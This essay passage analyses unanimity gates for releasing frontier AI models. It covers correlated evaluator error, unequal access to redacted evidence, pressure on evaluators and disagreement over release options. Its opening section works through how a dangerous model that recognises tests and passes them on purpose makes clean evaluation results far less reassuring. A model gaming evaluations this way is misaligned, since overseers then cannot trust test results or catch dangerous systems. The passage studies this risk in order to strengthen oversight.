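The most serious shared error would come from models that recognise tests. This possibility was METR's main point of disagreement in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes a related point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

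The effect on the evidence can be surprisingly large. Take the test from the earlier discussion of learning, which comes back clean for ten in eleven acceptable models and one in eleven dangerous ones. A clean result divides the odds of danger by ten, and five independent clean results divide them by 100,000. Now suppose that a dangerous model has a 30 per cent chance of recognising this kind of test, and that if it does, it passes every time. A dangerous model then passes one test with probability

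0.3 + 0.7 × (1/11) ≈ 0.36,

so one clean result divides the odds by only 0.91/0.36 = 2.5. Five clean results are slightly *less* reassuring than one. An acceptable model passes all five 62 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 30 per cent of the time, so they divide the odds by only 2.1. After several perfect results, a model that recognises tests has become a likelier explanation, because even an acceptable model would be expected to fail now and then.

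If evaluators overlook this possibility, they will all lower their predictions too far, and a unanimity gate will release models that it should block. If E allows for the possibility, five clean results lower E's prediction from 0.4 to about 0.19 per cent, and E still blocks the release. In both cases the gate follows Bewley's rule, which depends only on what evaluators believe and does not predict how often they are all wrong at the same time.

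### Different access to the evidence

Evaluators on a panel also differ greatly in what they can see. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When developers share more, they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and judge that current practice achieves at most the lowest. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

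More access can make an evaluator more worried. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, without access to the company's systems. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report also stated that AI had made Anthropic's research faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the company exceeded two overall. If a gate had required the factor to be below two, an evaluator with the public report would have cleared the model, while one with the private report might have objected.

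More access can also reassure an evaluator. In its June progress report, METR (2026) explained that deeper access had let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. An evaluator whose risk estimates range from 0.02 to 0.4 per cent blocks a release, but clears it if better information narrows the range to between 0.02 and 0.08 per cent.

Unequal access can make blocking more or less frequent. An outsider who admits to knowing little will have a wide range of probabilities and block often, while one who accepts the public report without question will block too rarely. Bewley's model assumes that every prior belongs in the set, but it is harder to justify giving an evaluator who has read a summary the same veto as one who has spent months with the records. A developer could require a minimum level of access for a vote, but it could then exclude a critic by refusing access.

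The obvious solution is to share the evidence, but redaction makes this harder. METR noted in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, with a few stated exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The heavy redactions in its November report on Anthropic were a bigger obstacle. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. When evidence like this is redacted, other evaluators can't treat METR's conclusion as a measurement, and they can't form their own. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

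Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere could also increase the risk. Showing the evidence in confidence to every evaluator on a panel would address that worry better than withholding the evidence from most of them.

### Reasons to report a lower number

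Real evaluators, unlike the priors in Bewley's model, have jobs they can lose. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

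Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right. But employees who believe the researchers may become more careful even if OpenAI's account is correct, and a few quieter evaluators could matter a great deal to a gate that depends on a single objection. Return to the five evaluators with independent errors, and suppose that all of them report half the risk they believe in:

| | Acceptable model released | Dangerous model released |
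|---|---|---|
| All five report what they believe | 42% | 0.01% |
| Four report half, one reports honestly | 68% | 0.25% |
| All five report half | 77% | 0.6% |

When pressure leads every evaluator to shade their prediction toward release, the dangerous model's chance of release rises more than fiftyfold. If one evaluator resists the pressure, that chance falls by more than half. Strategic voting could have a similar effect to shading, even without pressure. A stricter threshold would offset the shading only if the developer knew how large it was.

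Outside evaluators also have ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would require METR's staff to withdraw. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports suggest that it doesn't simply approve what the company writes, but they don't show whether it would be as firm if its answer could stop a release. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

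Governments can also put pressure on evaluators. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. This could lead to more blocking or less, depending on what the White House wants. It could also make evaluators' errors more alike, if several adjust their views to suit the same office.

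Some incentives work in the opposite direction. An evaluator whose reputation depends on spotting dangers may exaggerate them, and will lose little if a safe model isn't released. Cotra points out that scientists outside the companies stand to be harmed by a loss of control over AI but gain less than employees do from faster progress. A panel of these scientists might block more releases than employees with the same evidence would, and it isn't obvious which group's incentives are closer to the public's.

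### When evaluators disagree about the options

Staff at the leading laboratories disagree about more than probabilities. Besides the split over training new models, the people who spoke to Mills described a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Researchers who knew the likely consequences feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

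More than two dozen sources show that the worry is real, but not how common it is. The two companies employ thousands of people, and those who are content with their employer's decisions have less reason to call a journalist. If every worried employee had a veto, neither company would be likely to release anything.

Bewley's rule compares a proposal with a status quo, and these employees would not all agree on what the status quo is. A company that holds a model back usually goes on using it. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Suppose an employee values internal use at −3, public release at −2 because outsiders could then find the model's faults, and never having trained the model at 0. This employee would clear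 the release if the only alternative were holding the model back, and under the gate they would count as someone who thinks the release is safe enough.
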